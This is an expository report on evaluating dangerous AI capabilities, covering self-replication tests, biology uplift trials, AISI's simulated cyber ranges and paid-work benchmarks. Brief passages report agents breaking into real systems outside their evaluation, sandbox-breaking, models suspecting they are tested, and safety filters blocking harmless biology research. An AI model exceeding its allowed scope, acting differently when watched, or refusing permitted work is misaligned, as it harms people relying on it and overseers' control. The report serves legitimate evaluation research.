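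Component scores were uneven in AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), which tests the skills an AI agent would need for autonomous replication, meaning copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there. AISI divided this into obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights (the numbers set by training), copying the model onto new computers and persisting there, and built 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. However, models struggled to pass the identity checks that some service providers require and to set up copies that would last, and AISI judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

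If the ten attempts are independent, an agent with a 7% chance of success on each one has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. That may be enough for an agent that can keep trying without penalty, but an agent that has to get through several such components on the first try will almost certainly fail.

### Who finds the steps?

In a component test, someone has already divided the task into steps. In real work, the agent usually has to do this itself, and it may look in the wrong place or never think of the step that matters. Claude 2, for example, did much better on SWE-bench when it was given the right files.

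Test designers have tried to learn more from failed attempts by giving the agent some of the steps. Cybench, the 2024 set of hacking exercises, includes guided runs in which the agent answers intermediate questions on the way to the solution. This shows testers which parts of an exercise an agent can do even if it never completes the exercise alone. But each question also hints at what to look for, so success on the questions doesn't measure how often the agent would have found the steps by itself.

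Google DeepMind's 2024 milestone method was meant to estimate how often an agent completes tasks at which it rarely succeeds. The tester divides a task into milestones, measures how often the agent gets from each one to the next, and multiplies the results. If the agent gets stuck, the tester can restart it from the next milestone. An agent that has a 10% chance of getting through each of three stages will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. A tester could estimate the success rate for each stage from a few dozen attempts, without waiting for the agent to complete the whole task.

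Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues examined the method later that year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They found that it made estimates less noisy but underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, because its assumptions were too restrictive. For instance, an agent might reach the goal without passing through the tester's milestones. If the capability is dangerous, an underestimate makes the risk look smaller than it is.

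Later designs can give partial credit within a complete attempt, so testers don't have to multiply separate results. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 tasks in which an agent tries to replicate a published claim from the social or behavioural sciences, including finding new data. It records whether the attempt reaches the right overall result and also grades 3,128 checkpoints across three stages, about 80 per task. Testers can see where attempts fail and still measure success on the whole task directly.

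Component scores can also be too low because the tester has not found the best way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a cybersecurity example in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. An evaluator who had multiplied that 5% by the probabilities of the other steps would have concluded that the whole attack was almost impossible. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with partial ability at several components might learn what it lacks while working on the task, which makes success on the whole task still harder to predict from component scores.

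### Forecasting agents from ordinary benchmarks

Evaluators may be able to predict success on whole tasks without knowing the steps involved. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If some general ability explains most of the scores, evaluators could measure it with cheap tests and use it to forecast results on expensive ones.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, provided early evidence that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. They collected the scores of 77 models on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what is left,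 and so on. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

They also tried to predict how well models would work as agents. Using two collections of agent tasks, they held out the top tenth of the models and fitted a curve relating the other models' agent scores to their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores, although the models used to fit it were all much weaker. Programming ability was especially important to the prediction. This is evidence that tests of isolated skills can help predict how well models work as agents.

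Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, applied a similar approach to harder agent tests, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They first checked their methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, using earlier models to predict later ones. Predictions based on a general score from other benchmarks had a typical error of about 7 percentage points. The error was 8 points for predictions based on chatbot ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers, and about 15 points for those based only on a model's release date.

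Scores on the agent tests, however, depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the team's simple set of tools, while the best public system using the same model resolved 62%. The team therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for agents with a simple setup and 87% for the best available systems. A measure of the model's general ability is not enough to tell which forecast applies to a particular user or attacker.

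The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The index can therefore compare models that have not all been run on the same benchmarks.

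The number of general abilities researchers find depends on which models and tests they include. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, points out that different studies have found one, two or three. If every model in the sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability cannot explain differences between them and will not appear in the analysis. This is a serious problem for predicting whether models can do dangerous tasks, because if no current model can do one essential step, a general factor could explain nearly all the differences in benchmark scores without revealing that the step exists.

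Summarising scores is also statistically different from explaining them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers can test a theory of underlying abilities against data, but that principal component analysis does not supply a theory to test. It produces a largest component from any set of scores.

The ADeLe method starts with the demands of each question instead of the differences between models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of various subjects. A language model used written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale. The researchers then compared these ratings with the results of 15 models to estimate each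 model's abilities on the same scales. A model at level 2 on some ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if it is strong in every other respect, and an average score would hide this weakness.

The ADeLe Team used the profiles to predict whether each model would answer particular questions correctly. The team reports that, given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. These results are for kinds of task that were not used to fit the predictions.

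One of the scales, Volume, is closely related to the step formula. Zhou and colleagues observe that ten simple additions become a hard question if all ten answers must be correct, because there are more chances to make a mistake. Their method can therefore account for both the difficulty and the number of parts. However, the published predictions concern benchmark questions, such as those in the American SAT and law-school admission tests. They do not establish that the method works for an agent carrying out a project over several days, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version of their work.

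### What a correlation leaves open

A strong correlation between a skill test and a whole task means that models that score higher on one tend to score higher on the other, but it does not show how often any of them completes the task. Suppose three models score 90%, 95% and 99% on a skill test. Their success rates on the whole task could be 3%, 19% and 72%, as in the table above, or they could be 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The skill test ranks the models correctly in both cases, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know its actual success rate on the whole task.

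To learn how well component scores predict success on a whole task, evaluators have to run the whole task on at least some models. Ruan's team needed the agent scores of weaker models before it could predict GPT-4's. Once evaluators have several results spread between failure and success, they can fit a curve and use component tests to estimate the next model's score on the whole task. If every model so far has scored zero, they have very little to fit. This is often the case for the most dangerous capabilities, for which a forecast would be most useful.

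The relation can also change when developers train for a particular test. Suppose that models scoring 80% on a set of laboratory questions have completed 20% of laboratory projects, and models scoring 95% have completed half. A developer then raises a model's score from 80% to 95% by training it on thousands of similar questions. If the model has learned only how to answer such questions, it will still complete about 20% of projects, and a forecast based on earlier models will be far too high. If it has learned something useful about laboratory work, it may complete more than before, but there is no reason to expect half, because the earlier models that scored 95% had probably also improved at planning, noticing errors and other skills that this training did not target.

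Evaluators who rely on question scores can also underestimate an agent's ability to complete projects. If a developer trains an agent on complete projects but not on the questions, its success on projects might rise sharply while its question score barely changes.

Ordinary differences in training do not seem to destroy the relation between component scores and whole-task success. The 2024 study included models trained mainly on computer code and others trained on artificial text. Ruan and colleagues also published some of their predictions in advance, and these held up for models released over the following months, at least on several non-agent tasks. But the study did not test what happens when developers work hard to raise one particular score. An evaluator who suspects such training can run the whole task on the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

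## What tests of whole dangerous tasks add to risk judgments

For the most dangerous tasks, evaluators often have only scores on component skills. They must then decide what they can infer about the threat from a pass or a fail on a necessary skill.

### What a pass and a fail establish

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide a novice through some attack. Any model that could do this would need a certain skill, so it would pass a test of that skill. But the skill has harmless uses too, and 60% of the models that could not guide the attack would also pass. If the new model fails, the evaluator can rule out the threat. If it passes, the probability rises, by Bayes' rule, from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%.

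As models improve, more of the harmless ones also pass. Once they all pass, the test is saturated, and a pass leaves the evaluator's estimate at the initial 10%.

A test of the whole attack can change her mind much more. If 80% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones would complete it, a completed attack raises her estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 82%, and a failed one lowers it to about 2%. The 82% depends heavily on few harmless models passing. If the simulated target is so much easier than a real one that 30% of harmless models would pass, her estimate rises only to 23%. Completing the attack on an easy target is therefore not much better evidence of danger than passing a skill test.

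The example treats a failed skill test as conclusive, which Barnett and Thiergart dispute. They argue that a test can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, because the evaluator then only has to get more out of the model than an attacker could, rather than find its true limit. This may be feasible against amateurs, especially if the developer gives the evaluator a version without safety training. It is much harder against a state, and evaluators lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model.

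Their exception does not cover a model that is itself the threat and deliberately does badly on the test. Anthropic found that its November 2026 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated. The company said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

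A model's failure also rules out the threat only from people who need the skill it lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares an attacker's expertise, money and materials to the rungs of a ladder. A novice starts near the bottom, while a state laboratory is already near the top. A model that cannot troubleshoot an experiment may be useless to the novice but still help the laboratory with something else.

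### Righetti's case for harder tests

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call cited Luca Righetti's remark about passes and fails. He had made the full argument in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, in which he imagined the chief executive of an AI company ordering one test after another to find out whether a new model could teach someone to make a biological weapon.

The first results come from exams, in which models scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. Critics replied that anyone could look up the answers. AISI then used questions that a web search would not answer, and the best models did about as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything. These questions still tested knowledge, whereas people in a laboratory have to adapt written procedures to their own equipment and work out why those procedures fail. When the start-up FutureHouse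 tested troubleshooting, models did far worse than researchers with doctorates.

The chief executive can now release the model with some confidence. But if next year's model passes the troubleshooting test, she still won't know whether it is dangerous. A novice might not know what to ask, or might lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Righetti thought that even a laboratory study in which AI helped novices would be open to credible objections.

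His main worry was that a model might become dangerous before anyone had a test that could convince decision-makers. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Models might soon match experts on every existing test, and many decision-makers would still consider the evidence too weak to justify securing a model's weights or pausing development.

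Righetti therefore wanted evaluators to start from a test that would justify such measures and work backwards. His "gold standard" was a large randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. They would have to do everything themselves, including buying the equipment, except that trusted specialists could take over the most dangerous steps for safety. With 150 participants, the grants alone would cost $7.5 million.

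He left open whether 5% or 50% of participants would have to succeed before anyone should be alarmed, but he wanted people to agree on what would justify action before they had results. An earlier OpenAI study shows how hard it is to set such a threshold. It treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 from an expert as a sign of increased concern, but described that number as fairly arbitrary.

If the possible harm is large enough, a 16% chance can justify cheap precautions before a company has run a test like this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the statistics of such trials, which is that missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. Righetti's argument is strongest for measures so expensive that no one will take them on suspicion alone.

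### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

Virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The test covers practical knowledge that someone could misuse but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that do not require images. A model could therefore double the expert score and still get more than half of these questions wrong.

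By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on tests of this kind. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is a fairly direct check on how much a high-scoring model helps a novice in the laboratory. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors.

CSIS describes a study whose task falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Non-experts had to write a plan for recovering a virus, and those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if one in ten people would have succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with the model.

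Hong and colleagues found no such effect on completed laboratory work. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance, and no individual task showed a statistically significant difference either. Safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, cannot explain the result because the models ran without them.

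There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models succeeded more often at four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged, or more than double it. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

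Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enrolling enough participants in a trial to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. They also say that researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the effect is small enough to be safe before anyone claims safety. By that standard, the laboratory trial is useful evidence against a very large effect on these novices, but weaker evidence about a moderate one. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

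The result surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a companion study, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions implied that AI would more than double the success rate, and both overestimated how many people would succeed without it. This is good evidence that the laboratory trial provided information about risk that the question scores could not.

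Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, so a high score shows what a model can do for someone who asks questions the way an expert would. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did no better.

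The trial's age seriously limits its use for judging current risk. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and joining the tasks into one project, so it fell short of Righetti's gold standard. These omissions made the work easier than a real attempt, which makes the low success rates somewhat more reassuring. Because of the same omissions, a high success rate would not have shown that novices could complete a real project.

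The trial's finding is about undergraduates, so it also cannot rule out that AI helps experts. CSIS describes researchers who used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 that worked. This required trained people and a well-equipped laboratory.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

An agent can attempt an entire cyberattack on a simulated network in a few hours, which makes whole-task tests much easier to repeat in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI began with capture-the-flag puzzles and then built cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack over many steps. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI made this change because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

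The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, was the first range to matter for risk judgments. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so testers could see progress before any model completed the attack. The second range in the table, Zero Energy, is harder, and AISI first used it in late 2026.

| Results published | Model | Range | Result |
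|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps, never completed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Average of 22 steps, completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never completed |
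| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 11 uninterrupted runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 12 runs |

In April, the range clearly separated Mythos Preview from several other leading models that had done about as well on apprentice-level puzzles, of which Mythos Preview solved more than 85%, according to UC Today. But this compares a hard test with an easy one. On expert-level puzzles, figures in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. The two leading models were also the first two to complete the range, so a good skill test could have picked them out.

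After the April runs, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. No puzzle score could justify that conclusion about real targets, because a model might solve every kind of puzzle and still fail to get from one step of an attack to the next. AISI also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders.

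The narrow suite was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI kept the limit for its trend estimates because success rates without it were too high to measure a trend. The suite had still given useful warning that progress was speeding up. By February, AISI had used it to estimate that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November.

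In July, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed ones. On narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. On The Last Ones, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes the overall gap as wider on the ranges. The size of the gap matters for risk because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use. Judged only on the narrow tasks, these models would seem closer to carrying out a whole attack than they were.

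GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in that comparison, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI built this range to answer the main objection to the earlier one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that experts had reviewed. The agents received a goal but no hints. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

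A setup error weakens the result somewhat. The agents could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, although they had no login details. AISI said this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The runs are therefore good evidence about an attacker who already has internal access, but poor evidence about an outsider. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

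AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve the models' results, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. But the danger to a particular company also depends on its defences. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond. Its network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks.

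Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to close possible attack routes and fix flaws within hours rather than days. He acknowledged that the advice was not new, but said it had become more urgent.

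Zero Energy gave little advance warning. It took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The published results go from no completions to completion in every uninterrupted run, the kind of jump Open Philanthropy had hoped to avoid by asking for scores that rise gradually. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, shows a less abrupt change on 226 separate challenges using real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

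Harder tests are also expensive to build and run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that one company, asked to build a test around serious unpublished software flaws, expected to pay $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Some evaluators told Axios they had only days to study a model before its release. Such tests can also do harm. In 2026, agents undergoing cyber evaluation broke into real systems outside the test.

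### Which evidence moved developers' decisions

Developers first strengthened their biology safeguards without a whole-task result. In July 2025, while Hong and colleagues' trial was still under way, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, a level that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May with Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule the risk out.

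Skill tests were enough to justify safeguards here because the companies had decided to add them unless they could rule the danger out. Earlier models' failures on these tests had been a reason to rule it out, and the companies lost that reason once a model passed. If they had instead required proof that a novice could succeed, the same scores would not have justified safeguards. The laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices, but this doesn't make the precautions a mistake, since nobody knew the result at the time and later models might help novices more.

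Precautions of this kind hinder legitimate researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping harmless work. It kept blocking requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In November, Help Net Security still described the filters on Fable 5.2 as blocking most biology research tasks and passing them to an older model. Better evidence about which kinds of help matter to an attacker could let a developer block fewer requests.

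Anthropic's next biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it in August. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company gave expert teams a long planning exercise. This was closer to a whole task than a set of questions, though still on paper. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at literature searches and computational analysis, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

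Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The exercise helps justify this decision in a way that separate tests of literature search and computation could not, because the model was strong at both. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it. Righetti had left that question open. If a company decides after seeing the results, outsiders cannot know in advance when it will act, even if the test is realistic.

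OpenAI had stronger evidence for its decision on cyberattack than for its decision on biology. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives two of the results that came with the announcement. The model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browser and operating-system targets without human help.

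A perfect benchmark score alone would have left the usual doubt about whether the model could carry out the remaining steps of an attack. Finding previously unknown flaws is more persuasive evidence, even though it is only one part of an attack on a company, because nobody could have planted the answer and an attacker could use such a flaw against anyone running the affected software.

AISI published its Zero Energy results three months later. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare wrote in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the models' experiments and custom-built tools support OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The test of a whole network attack confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made on other evidence.

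## What benchmark scores miss about paid work

Paid work lets evaluators compare benchmark scores with what happens when people use AI on the job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page about one of the tests below, argues that research benchmarks often test isolated skills and so offer limited insight into how far automation has come. The evidence largely supports this, but it also shows that a whole-task test can mislead if its grader applies a lower standard than a client or employer would.

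### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main version. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

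Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's, compared with 35 points before it.

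Some rejected patches worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Issues rarely include these standards, and the tests don't check them. Other patches passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also be too strict, because tests written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions. METR checked a small sample for this error and found it in one of 27 issues.

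Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems, and it does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

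The study bears on the premise that whole-task scores are more informative. SWE-bench already covers nearly everything between an issue and a patch, yet its scores were too high because the grader checked only part of what maintainers care about. A funder who wants to know how useful agents are therefore has to ask what the grader checks as well as how much of the task the benchmark covers.

### When an assistant slows people down

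In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI helps people who already know their work well. In this METR trial, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task, with equal odds. The developers submitted their finished work for ordinary review, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer requested.

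The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

An AI assistant can succeed fairly often and still save no time. The best models of early 2025 slowed some developers down even though they could resolve about 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes without AI. With AI, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and waiting, then 15 minutes checking the work. The work is usable 40% of the time, and otherwise she does the task herself. Her average time is 25 + 0.6 × 60, or 61 minutes. If the work were usable 70% of the time, the average would fall to 43 minutes.

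These numbers are invented, but developers in the trial lost time in the same ways. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The evidence for any one cause is weak, because the trial was too small to test them separately. The team thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

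A benchmark score leaves out the user's own ability, which partly determines how much an assistant helps. A developer who would have needed all day for a task may gain a lot from using a model, while one who would have needed 20 minutes for the same task may lose time with the same model.

### More code, but few more releases

The trial timed individual tasks. Two later studies examined what developers produced over months of ordinary work, with newer tools.

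In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before the changes are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

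Not all of that increase was due to AI, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month, is an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

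The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

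The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a merged pull request is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people read the code. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed automatic tests, and the company's count would include such patches if nobody looked closely. He and colleagues say their checks do not show how much the added code is worth.

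*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to the release of software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare people who adopted AI tools with similar users a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version that others can use.

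| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks where people still do the work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that extra code cannot make up for a shortage of human effort at all. To see what 0.25 implies, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, with both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

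(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of value, because a developer may put more into each one. The researchers therefore looked at four app marketplaces. Releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of them and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

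### Three tests built from office work and freelance projects

Both studies measured people working with AI. Three benchmarks instead give an AI system a piece of professional work and evaluate its output.

*GDPval* is OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that the tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. One task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment as an account manager would, using a client's request and a price list and following international health standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

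When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6% in blind comparisons on 220 tasks (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with experts preferring its work on 60% of tasks and calling 14% a tie (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

These tasks are only partly whole, because each asks for a bounded product, such as a spreadsheet or a report. The instructions and files supply everything the system needs except what it can find on the web. The system cannot ask the client questions or revise its work after comments. A real account manager might have to find out what the client needs, negotiate the price and sort out a late delivery. A score of 74% therefore means that AI can produce many of the documents these jobs require, but it is much weaker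 evidence that AI could do the jobs.

The *Remote Labor Index* uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Scale AI says the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, while some much longer projects raised the average to 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, judging it as a reasonable client would. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

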